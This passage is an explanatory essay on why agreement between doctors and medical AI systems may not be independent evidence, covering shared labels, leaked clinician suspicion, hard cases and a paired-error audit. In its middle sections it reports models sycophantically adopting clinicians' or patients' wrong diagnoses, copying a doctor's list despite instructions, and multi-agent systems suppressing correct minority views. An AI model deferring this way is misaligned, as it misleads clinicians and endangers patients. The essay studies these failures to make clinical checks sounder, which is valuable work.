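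Developers can avoid some of these shared errors by training on something other than clinicians' opinions. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents a 2021 study of arthritic knees by Pierson and colleagues as an attempt to remedy disparities in how medicine diagnoses pain. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used X-rays from 2,877 people to train a network to predict each knee's pain score, rather than a radiologist's grade of the visible damage. If the radiologists' grading scheme omits a source of pain, a network trained on their grades will omit it too, and will agree with them that a painful knee is only mildly affected. A network trained on pain scores might detect it. The network was not fully independent of radiologists, however, because Pierson and colleagues also trained it to predict 19 radiological features,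 which presumably taught it something of how radiologists read a knee.

A training label can be misleading even if it doesn't come from a clinician's judgement. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care, using their past healthcare costs as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A doctor who takes a thin medical record as a sign of good health could make the same mistake about the same patients, even though the algorithm didn't learn from doctors' judgements.

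To detect inherited mistakes, a hospital can ask the developer whether the training labels could have contradicted the clinician who was treating the patient. They could have if a second team checked each scan against six months of follow-up, but not if the developer took the diagnosis from the discharge letter. A biopsy can contradict the doctor who ordered it, but doctors order one only when they are suspicious. If the developer labels every mole that was not biopsied as harmless, the melanomas that nobody suspected go into the training data as harmless.

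### The clinician's suspicion in the data

In the note version of the embolism case, the doctor's words convey her suspicion to the AI, but her actions can convey it too. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *clinician-initiated data* for anything in the record that results from a clinician's decision, such as an order for a non-routine test. It excludes the test result, which depends on the patient's body. The paper cites an earlier finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to survive the next three years than patients with a normal count from a test at an unusual hour. Somebody who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried, and in those data the worry predicted survival better than the result did.

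Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained networks on 42.9 million hospital stays to find out how much a program can predict from such traces. The networks received demographic details, some facts about the admission, and the first day's charges. A charge can show that the hospital ran a test for heart damage, but not the result. The networks scored 0.89 at predicting which patients would die in hospital, where 0.5 would be guessing. A published model that had the full records scored 0.95. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that models with scores like these may be relying on clinicians' own judgments, which are reflected in the tests they order.

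The warning is reasonable, but the comparison can't show that any particular model does this. Demographic and admission details alone accounted for most of the networks' performance, and two models can get similar scores from different information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a model that hospitals were already using. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model warned staff at hundreds of American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Kamran and colleagues scored its predictions for 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in three ways:

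| Predictions included | Score |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those that also came before clinicians ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test | 0.47 |

The last score is no better than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the criteria, so a prediction could be early by the formal definition and still come after the doctor suspected sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians considered real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. The Epic model also had antibiotics among its inputs, so an alert that a doctor saw just after prescribing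 them may have reflected her own opinion.

The fall in the Epic model's score from 0.62 to 0.47 overstates how much the model borrows from clinicians, though. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders and used data such as vital signs and age. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Early in a stay, there is less information about every patient, and those who will develop sepsis don't yet look very ill. Perhaps a little over half of the Epic model's fall comes from these difficulties.

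A rebuilt version does much better on the same kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it at four health systems, where it scored 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria. Counting only predictions made before clinicians acted lowered the range to 0.80 to 0.90. The new version still uses records of drugs and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Even so, most of its accuracy evidently doesn't depend on seeing the clinicians' first response to the illness.

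Wong and colleagues labeled a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone with sepsis who was never treated. If the doctor and the model both miss such a patient, the model's miss counts as a correct prediction. Agreement on "no sepsis" will therefore look more reliable than it is, and adding more patients under the same definition would not correct this.

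Photographs can also reflect a clinician's suspicion. If dermatologists tend to photograph the moles that worry them beside a ruler, a network trained on those photographs can learn to treat rulers as a sign of melanoma.

Each input can be tested by asking whether it would exist, and look the same, if the clinician had suspected nothing. A heart tracing passes if the emergency department records one for every breathless patient on arrival. If the doctor ordered it because she suspected a clot, the waveform is still new evidence, but the existence of the tracing only reflects her suspicion. The distinction also matters after a reassuring result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a serious condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out, while the model still puts the patient at high risk because she ordered the test. The disagreement between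 them would then come from her own earlier suspicion.

### The same guideline

A doctor who learned the Wells score as a student and a language model trained on guidelines and textbooks will both tend to be wrong where the score is wrong. Suppose the woman with the swollen calf had her knee operation 29 days ago instead of two weeks ago. The operation now falls just outside the four-week limit, so her score drops from 4.5 to 3, below the threshold for "likely", unless the doctor adds points based on the doctor's own opinion. The woman's risk is unlikely to have changed much between day 28 and day 29. If the doctor and the AI both put her in the lower group, their agreement is evidence that they applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule fits this patient.

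Clinicians and AI systems share some errors. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, note that language models have repeated race-based medicine, advice that treats patients differently by race without good biological grounds. They call for research on whether combining human and AI judgements reduces such biases or amplifies the ones that both already have. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, write that a model trained largely on medical text written by people may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians.

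They also warn against inferring too much from a shared name for a mistake. Doctors "anchor" when they fix on their first impression of a patient. Language models do something similar, plausibly because of what the prompt contains and the order it comes in. The two could easily go wrong on different patients, so a shared tendency to anchor doesn't show that they make the same errors.

The hospital can ask whether either the doctor or the AI would detect an error in the guideline for this kind of patient. It can test this with patients just outside a cut-off, or with a condition whose guideline has recently changed, and see whether the doctors and the AI both still give the old advice. A network trained on heart tracings and the results of later scans has never processed a guideline, so it could detect such an error. A language model given only the doctor's summary of the points in the Wells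 score probably could not.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Even if a hospital removed all of these links, the doctor's and the AI's errors would probably still not be independent. In 1985, as Amoei and colleagues recount, Eckhardt and Lee explained why the same problem arises when several teams write the same program separately. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programs with different designs tend to fail on the hard ones. Software engineers had therefore been too optimistic in assuming that the versions would fail independently and that a system could rely on the majority.

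The argument also applies to diagnosis. Suppose 1,000 patients have a clot. In 800 of them the signs are clear, and the doctor and the AI each miss 5% of the clots. The other 200 have been breathless for years from heart disease, which makes a new clot harder to detect at the bedside and on the heart tracing. In this group, the doctor and the AI each miss 50%. Within each group, the AI is no more likely to miss a clot the doctor missed than one the doctor caught.

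The doctor misses 40 of the 800 patients in the first group and 100 of the 200 in the second, or 14% overall. The AI also misses 14%. Someone who knew only these totals and assumed independence would expect them to miss about 20 of the same patients (14% of 14% of 1,000). They actually both miss 2 patients in the first group (5% of 5% of 800) and 50 in the second (half of half of 200), for a total of 52, more than two and a half times the expected number.

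In general, when two parties find the same patients equally hard,

P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across patients

Here the sum is 0.0196 + 0.0324, or 0.052. The variance is zero only if every patient is equally hard, so if difficulty varies at all, the two will share more misses than independence predicts.

If the doctor and the AI find different patients hard, the covariance of their miss rates, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose the AI's 200 hard patients all have clots that the doctor finds easy to detect. Each still misses 14%, but only about 12 patients are missed by both, fewer than the 20 that independence predicts. An AI's accuracy therefore helps more when it extends to the patients doctors find hard.

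Difficulty also affects how a doctor should interpret a single agreement. Suppose that 10% of the patients in each group have a clot and that the doctor and the AI each have a specificity of 90%. If both clear a patient who has heart disease, she has a 3.3% chance of a clot. If both clear a patient without heart disease, the chance is about 0.03%. The average across all patients is 0.7%, which is far too low for the first patient and far too high for the second.

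In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested engineers' assumption that independently developed versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on each of 27 versions, and the versions failed together substantially more often than the assumption predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that a doctor and an AI make errors independently. However, a doctor and an AI presumably differ more than two versions of one program do, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much their errors will overlap in a hospital.

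Breast screening provides some evidence of shared errors. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that both radiologists had missed. According to Amoei and colleagues' summary of the result, lesions that are difficult for radiologists to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

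However, the overlap is only partial. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports on 95 cancers, of which 15 were missed by at least one human first reader and 8 were missed by the AI, so the AI must have found at least 7 of the 15. The cancers the AI missed averaged 10 mm, against 16 mm for those that people missed. Four of the 15 appeared as a subtle asymmetry or a patch of denser tissue, and the AI missed none of that kind. Several people read each patient's images, so these totals don't show whether the AI was better than a typical radiologist.

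At the bedside, a doctor can ask whether several competent colleagues, working separately, would disagree about the patient. If they would, she should give the AI's agreement less weight than its average record suggests. She won't identify every hard case this way. The radiologists in Jiang and colleagues' study agreed about the cancers they both missed, and only later evidence revealed the mistake. To find such cases, a hospital has to review patients whom everyone cleared and who later turned out to be ill.

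### How far human and AI errors overlap

Some reports of shared errors compare AI systems only with one another. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave 32 real cases, mostly orthopaedic, to seven systems from different companies. All seven failed 11 of the cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture, and on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The graders also noted plans that reproduced a guideline without using the X-ray. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second vendor's system is not really a second opinion.

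That seems broadly right for cases like these, but the numbers support it less strongly than they appear to. The systems failed 79% of the time on average, so even if their failures had been independent, all seven would have failed together on about 6 of the 32 cases. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the time, against 66.8% expected by chance. The matching wrong options are stronger evidence, but several of them were answers systems had already given when the question was open-ended. Sharma and colleagues had also picked cases with features they expected to defeat pattern matching.

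They attribute the shared failures to training data that the systems have in common, but the pattern would look much the same if the cases were simply hard. Doctors' results on the same 32 cases would help to separate the two explanations, but no doctors attempted them. If doctors succeeded where all seven systems failed, the training data would be the more likely cause, and a doctor's agreement with one of the systems would be much better evidence than agreement between two systems.

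Byun and Wilder's forecasting study compared people's errors with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.96 on questions about future events and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. The correlation was negative in only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and task that the study tested.

The figure of 0.96 would be alarming in a hospital, but forecasting probably inflates it. Suppose two people each put the chance of heads at 50% before every toss of a coin. Their errors will always be identical because the coin is random, even though neither has made a mistake. Many future events are partly random too. A patient, by contrast, either has a clot or doesn't when the doctor examines her, and error independence concerns mistakes among patients with the same true condition. The 0.22 may be closer to what a doctor should expect, but it comes from a very different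 task.

The best evidence on shared errors in diagnosis itself comes from Zöller and colleagues, who compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals. The physicians left the correct diagnosis out of their lists in 49% of cases, and the models left it out of their top five in 34% to 54%. If the misses were unrelated, a physician and a model would both miss the diagnosis in 17% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. The reported percentages imply that both missed it in about 24% to 34%, a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

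Case difficulty probably explains much of this, since cases that are hard for physicians also seem to be hard for language models. When Zöller and colleagues combined the answers of five physicians, the group missed the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases. The models missed it in 68% to 83% of the cases the group missed, far above their usual rate.

But a physician and a model can miss the same diagnosis without agreeing on a wrong one. Pairs of models ranked the same wrong diagnosis first more often than physician-model pairs did, which is the main reason Zöller and colleagues describe human and AI errors as complementary. They also note that when a physician and a model were both wrong, their diagnoses matched less often than they did overall. That comparison is less informative, because the overall rate includes cases where they matched because both were right.

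Physicians' and models' errors may overlap more on a ward than they did in the study. Physicians using an app, with no patient at stake, probably made some careless mistakes that a model would be unlikely to share. But everyone in the study received the same written summary, whereas a doctor who can examine the patient has evidence the model lacks, which could make their errors overlap less. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models miss fewer cases, but the ones they still miss may be those doctors find hardest, so the correlation could be higher or lower.

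The variety of possible wrong answers protects a doctor only when the question is open, so it doesn't help with a system that can output only "clot" or "no clot". Among the invented patients, the correlation between false alarms was 0.33 in the partly shared case, where the chance of a clot after two positive judgements was 67% instead of 88%. Zöller and colleagues' correlation of 0.3 is for missed diagnoses in written cases, so the doctor can't simply use it for false alarms, but it makes 67% a more sensible starting point than 88%.

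## Keeping the two judgements separate

Shared labels, guidelines and hard cases can correlate the errors of a doctor and an AI even when neither sees the other's answer. If one sees the other's answer before giving its own, that answer may also influence its own. On the chart, the resulting agreement looks the same as agreement between two opinions formed separately.

### When the AI follows the clinician

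In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group the AI answered first. In the other, each doctor listed three possible diagnoses, then pasted the case and the list into the system, which produced five diagnoses of its own. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the system's instructions told the model to finish an independent analysis before considering the doctor's answers.

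The model often failed to keep its judgement separate from the doctor's. After the trial, Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group. The model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when it answered second, and in 3% (1 of 29) when it answered first. For the 3% figure, they compared the model's lists with those that doctors in the other group had written about the same cases, so it estimates how often a full match occurs without any influence. On that estimate, about 13 of the 14 matches arose because the model had the doctor's list.

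The sample is small, and a list of five can include a doctor's three ideas without leaving out the model's best one. But the copying would have been hard to notice, because the system's final table attributed each diagnosis to the clinician, the AI or both, and a diagnosis the model had copied could appear under "both".

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the same effect on 61 published hospital cases, using 21 configurations of eight newer and older models. They ran each model on the case alone, then again with an expert clinician's diagnoses and planned tests added. The model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's in 65.8% of runs without the clinician's input and 93.5% of runs with it.

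The models also included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, but the expert's list always contained it, so copying alone could explain the gain. When Lopez and colleagues supplied a clinician's list that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average than they had alone. The effect varied widely between models; GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall at its high reasoning setting.

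Lopez and colleagues then simulated a clinician disputing the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% of the time when the clinician was defending a plausible mistake. GPT-4o is therefore very close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, and a doctor who persuades it learns almost nothing about her patient. GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched about 26% of the time when the clinician was right and 6% when the clinician was wrong. Its agreement was about four times as likely when the clinician was right, which makes it real evidence, but it also rejected most of the valid corrections.

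Doctors' mistakes may be the kind that models adopt most readily, because a doctor who is wrong about a breathless patient will usually have in mind a close alternative to the correct diagnosis. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning any new symptom. The models adopted the wrong diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations overall, and in 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted a disease the researchers had invented, but it adopted the close alternative 10.7% of the time.

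These rates do not transfer directly to doctors. A doctor's opinion is better evidence than a patient's guess, so a sensible system should move further towards it. Still, the study casts doubt on the common practice of checking a model by asking "Are you sure?" A simulated patient who expressed mild doubt, without naming any disease, changed the model's leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who named one. If the model changes its answer when a doctor asks, the question itself may have caused the change.

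### When the clinician follows the AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Training does not seem to remove it. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half on diagnostic reasoning and 18 points lower on their first-choice diagnosis. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM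 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The scores average over all six cases, so if scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the loss on the altered ones was about twice the average loss. But the comparison group could consult correct suggestions, and the trial had no group without access to the AI. So part of the gap may come from help that the first group missed, and we can't tell from the trial how much worse they did than they would have without the AI. This matters less for somebody weighing an agreement, because the doctors' answers changed with the AI's whether it helped one group or harmed the other.

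Advice from people has a similar effect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with written advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. But Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, whereas software can show its advice before they start.

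A 2026 mammography experiment led by Filippo Pesapane offers little evidence that doctors resist bad advice better after committing to their own answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists rated 200 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw the altered rating first, they followed it in 36.1% of readings. When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%.

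The two figures measure slightly different things, since the first may include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. Six readers are also too few to settle the matter, and a larger study suggests the opposite. In that study, Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, on skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the physicians' accuracy held up when the AI was wrong, but that even they deferred to it more when they saw its answer first.

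If a doctor answers before seeing the AI's output and somebody saves her answer, nothing the AI produces later can alter it. Her final answer may still be influenced by the AI, so anyone checking whether two separate judgements agreed should compare the AI's output with her first answer.

How strongly doctors follow an AI also varies a good deal between experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Both mammography experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate, so they show that an AI can change radiologists' answers, but not how often it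 does so in practice.

In Pesapane's experiment, adding heat maps to the AI's ratings roughly halved both kinds of mistake. But the heat maps came in the last of three rounds with the same mammograms, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. A hospital would be unwise to rely on explanations to keep the two judgements separate.

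### Four ways to arrange the work

A hospital can control what each party has seen at the moment it answers.

| Workflow | What the doctor has seen when she first answers | What the AI has received when it answers | Answers free of the other's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, note shared | The patient | The findings and her opinion | Hers |
| AI first | The patient and the AI's answer | The findings | The AI's |
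| In parallel | The patient | Whatever is in the record so far | Both, unless the record already contains her suspicion |
| Findings only | The patient | The findings without her opinion | Both |

A clinician who answers first can still use the AI's output to correct her mistakes. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed difficult hormonal disorders and then reviewed an AI system's output. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses. Answering first may take somewhat longer. Doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did, but this difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six participants who had broken the instructions, the difference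 grew to about 90 seconds.

A doctor who has formed her own view may also give the AI too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar's talk at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* described a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI outperformed 78% of them, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy. His group thought the radiologists had given its output too little weight. He proposed showing the AI's answer only when the clinician is unsure. That would leave her confident judgements untouched, but it would also withhold the AI's help when she is confident and wrong.

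Showing doctors the AI's answer first may produce better decisions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% overall, against 82% for those who answered first and 75% for doctors without AI. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is harder to attribute to chance. A hospital that cares only about those decisions could reasonably choose this order.

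Agreement between the doctor and the AI loses value as evidence when she sees the AI's answer first. In the invented group of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a clot, the doctor detects 80 clots and the AI detects 85. Each raises 90 false alarms, and their errors are independent. Suppose she now sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in a third of the cases where her own would have differed, which is close to the rate in the mammography experiment. She then detects about 82 clots and still raises 90 false alarms, so the AI has made her slightly more accurate.

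But the clinician and the AI system now both flag about 74 patients who have a clot and 36 who don't, so when they agree on a clot, they are right 67% of the time. If they had judged separately, their agreement on a clot would have been right 88% of the time.

Working in parallel keeps either answer from influencing the other, but the AI cannot prompt the doctor to look for something while she is examining the patient, and somebody has to compare the answers and deal with any conflict. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, because a rule that one party always gives way would erode the separation. That clinician should receive the findings without either answer. Few hospitals could afford this for every disagreement, so they would probably have to reserve it for those where a mistake could do serious harm.

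Even when the doctor and the AI start work at the same time, an opinion already in the record can influence both judgements without anyone noticing. For example, both may have read a triage note with the words "breathless, possible clot".

Giving the AI only the findings keeps its judgement separate from the doctor's, and the timing then hardly matters. The AI can answer an hour after the doctor, as long as nothing it receives contains her opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some of the six doctors who broke the instructions kept the judgements separate by accident, because they pasted in the case without their own answers.

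It is difficult to decide what counts as a finding. "Right calf 3 cm larger than the left" is a finding, and "suspected embolism" is an opinion. But the doctor's note may be the only place that mentions the knee operation, or that the breathlessness began suddenly while the patient was sitting still. If the hospital withholds the whole note, the AI loses evidence that a good colleague would want. Even a carefully edited list of findings reflects some of the doctor's suspicion, since the doctor may have measured the calves only because she was thinking of a clot.

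A hospital can compromise by running a model on the findings alone, saving the output, and starting a new session with the full note. This would not work with a doctor, who can't forget an opinion after hearing it. The first output is the one to count as a separate opinion, but the second may be the better guide to treatment. If the model returns "pneumonia" from the findings and "embolism" from the full note, a few more runs on the note without the words "suspected embolism" can help show whether the clinician's suspicion or some fact in the note produced the agreement.

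Lopez and colleagues likewise advise getting an answer from an easily influenced model before entering the clinician's reasoning. They also found that adding a sentence saying the clinician was not confident in her reasoning restored the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading input. If her opinion has to be included, the hospital could add this sentence, but it would have to do so every time, because a doctor who is wrong usually doesn't know it. Her opinion would still be part of the model's input, so the model's agreement would not be independent of it.

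### When the same opinion comes back several times

Some medical AI systems consist of several language-model agents that play different specialists, discuss a case and return a joint answer. A doctor who agrees with that answer might count the agents' unanimity as several opinions in her favour. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an automated auditor to examine the discussions in 14,400 runs of six such systems. In one run, an agent mistook the label on a tissue specimen for a surgical clamp, and the later discussion built on the mistake.

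The auditor found that agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.4% of cases. This is less serious than it sounds, because a single repetition was enough for a case to count, and an agent that was right to begin with may have good reason to repeat itself. Two less common failures are more worrying. In 28.8% of cases, the final answer relied on the authority of an agent's assigned role instead of checking the evidence, and in 5.1% a wrong consensus suppressed a correct minority view.

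Further discussion did not obviously help. Zhu and colleagues report that reliance on authority rose from 35% the first time a system combined its agents' views to 69% by the third, though the cases that needed a third attempt may have been harder. The rates are also approximate, because medical experts reviewed a sample of the failures the auditor had flagged and rejected about a quarter. But the audit gives a doctor good reason not to count the agents as separate colleagues, because they work from the same case, often with the same underlying model, and can see one another's answers.

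Running one model many times has a similar limit. Lopez and colleagues gave models a clinician's plan that included harmful steps, ran each case 20 times, and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32% to 5%. For GPT-4o, though, 30% remained. A vote among runs removes mistakes that vary between runs but keeps those the model makes consistently. Twenty identical outputs show that the model's answer is stable, but they are still only one opinion about the patient.

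### A record of who knew what, and when

One person's opinion can also start to look like several as it passes through a hospital. A doctor writes "suspected embolism" in her note. Someone copies it into the scan request, a nurse mentions it at handover, and a program that summarises charts includes it in the evening summary. A doctor starting the night shift may find four mentions of embolism that all go back to the first doctor.

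She can discount the copies only if the record shows where each opinion came from. Suppose the woman's chart states that the clinician and the AI both suspect a clot. The log behind that sentence might contain any of these histories:

- The doctor saved her opinion at 10:31 and opened the AI's output at 10:33. The AI had received only the heart tracing, which the department records for every breathless patient on arrival.
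- The AI's output was on the doctor's screen at 10:24, and she saved her opinion at 10:31.
- The doctor saved her opinion at 10:31, and at 10:33 the hospital sent her whole note to the AI.

The night doctor can count two separate judgements if the AI received only the heart tracing and the first doctor formed an opinion before seeing the output. If the first doctor saw the output first, it may have shaped that opinion. If the AI received the whole note, its output may repeat the first doctor's judgement.

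To support this, the hospital needs to save the doctor's first answer before showing her the AI's. It also needs to record the exact input the AI received, the model version, the output, and the time she opened it. It should save her final answer separately, without overwriting the first. Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to make access to a vendor's logs a condition of purchase, since the logs may be hard to get later.

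The log should also include the reason for any change of mind. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. Some said that it had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A resident who then sees the overlooked finding has checked a piece of evidence herself, but if she changed her rating out of trust, her final answer adds no evidence to the AI's.

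The form can distort the record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a doctor can accept the AI's diagnosis with one click but has to type a paragraph to reject it, the log will contain some agreements made partly to avoid typing. Requiring her to write one sentence in either case would be fairer.

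A log can record when the output appeared on the clinician's screen, but not whether a colleague had already told her what it was, or whether she typed a careless first answer because she knew the AI's was coming. When it is unknown whether she made her judgement before learning the AI's, it is safer to count their agreement as a single opinion. For the invented patients, that puts the chance of a clot at a little under 50% rather than 88%.

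## Measuring shared error on real cases

A hospital can measure the errors that doctors and an AI share if it saves each doctor's first answer and the AI's separate output, and knows the correct diagnosis for each patient. It counts how often both were wrong about the same patient, then compares that count with the number expected if their errors were independent.

### The paired-error audit

Amoei and colleagues propose that every hospital do this on its own cases before it adopts a language model. Their *paired-error audit* has four steps:

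1. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan for each case without seeing the model's output.
2. Evaluators run the model on the same information. They lock it first, so that its version and instructions stay the same throughout.
3. They score both answers against a reference standard that they chose in advance.
4. They put each case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong.

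Overall accuracy can't replace these counts. Two models might each be right 90% of the time, but one might fail on exactly the cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right.

In the second step, "the same information" should not include the clinician's own opinion. If the system works from heart tracings, it makes more sense to give the clinician and the system the information each would have in practice.

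Amoei and colleagues also advise running the audit again with clinicians using the model. The first audit shows which of the clinicians' mistakes the model could catch, but not whether the clinicians would accept the correction. The hospital should also repeat the audit after any significant update to the model. A new version may be more accurate on average but less useful as a check if its remaining errors fall on the patients whom clinicians also get wrong.

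### A worked example

Amoei and colleagues imagine an audit of 1,000 cases with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 845 | 60 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% of 7.5% of cases, which is 0.71%, or about 7 of the 1,000. They are both wrong in 15 cases, or 1.5%, about 2.1 times as many. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 2.5%, which excludes 0.71%, so independence is unlikely to explain the result.

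If the task has only two possible answers, the clinicians and the model agree on 860 cases and are wrong in 15 of them, or 1.7%. If their errors were independent, about 0.8% of their agreed answers would be wrong. The overlap in their errors roughly doubles the risk that an agreed answer is wrong, but that risk is still much lower than the clinicians' own error rate of 9.5%.

Before the audit, the hospital sets a limit on the rate of shared error, above which it will not adopt the model. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, 1.2 times the rate that independence predicts, which makes the limit 0.86% here. The whole confidence interval lies above this limit, so the model fails.

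That seems strict for a model that was right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians got wrong. A worse model can also have a better ratio. A model that was wrong in 20% of cases, with errors independent of the clinicians', would have a ratio of exactly 1, but it would share 19 errors with them instead of 15, and 2.6% of its agreements with them would be wrong. Amoei and colleagues guard against this by also requiring the model to be accurate enough. A hospital that wants to rely on agreements could more simply set a limit on the share of them that are wrong.

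The audit also needs a very large number of cases. If the confidence interval includes the limit, Amoei and colleagues treat the result as undecided, and the hospital must judge more cases or restrict how it uses the model. They calculate that, at these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An audit of 1,000 cases can reveal a bad overlap, but a good system would rarely pass it, because the hospital would expect seven shared errors and would have to find two or fewer for the whole interval to fall below the limit.

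Serious harm is rarer still. If it occurs in about 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases would include about ten with serious harm. Amoei and colleagues describe this as a minimum for detecting a problem, but not enough to measure it precisely. Hospitals using the same version of a model could pool their counts, although a pooled figure might hide a problem at one of them.

### Dermatologists and a melanoma classifier

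As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published these four counts for a language model and the unaided clinicians of a hospital that planned to use it. But *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) gives similar counts for an older system, the melanoma classifier that Chanda and colleagues tested on clinicians in 2022. The counts cover 109 clinicians, who each diagnosed about 14 images as melanoma or a harmless mole before seeing any advice.

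| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 853 | 146 | 999 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 359 | 150 | 509 |
| **Total** | 1,212 | 296 | 1,508 |

Wies and colleagues did not calculate the overlap in errors, but it can be worked out from their counts. The clinicians were right 66.2% of the time and the classifier 80.4%. They agreed on 1,003 diagnoses, of which 853 (85.0%) were right. If their errors had been independent, both would have been right about 803 times and both wrong about 100 times, so 88.9% of their agreements would have been right. Both were actually wrong 150 times, about 50% more than expected.

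The usual measure of such overlap is *phi*, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no facts, in this case whether the clinician was wrong and whether the classifier was wrong. For these counts it is

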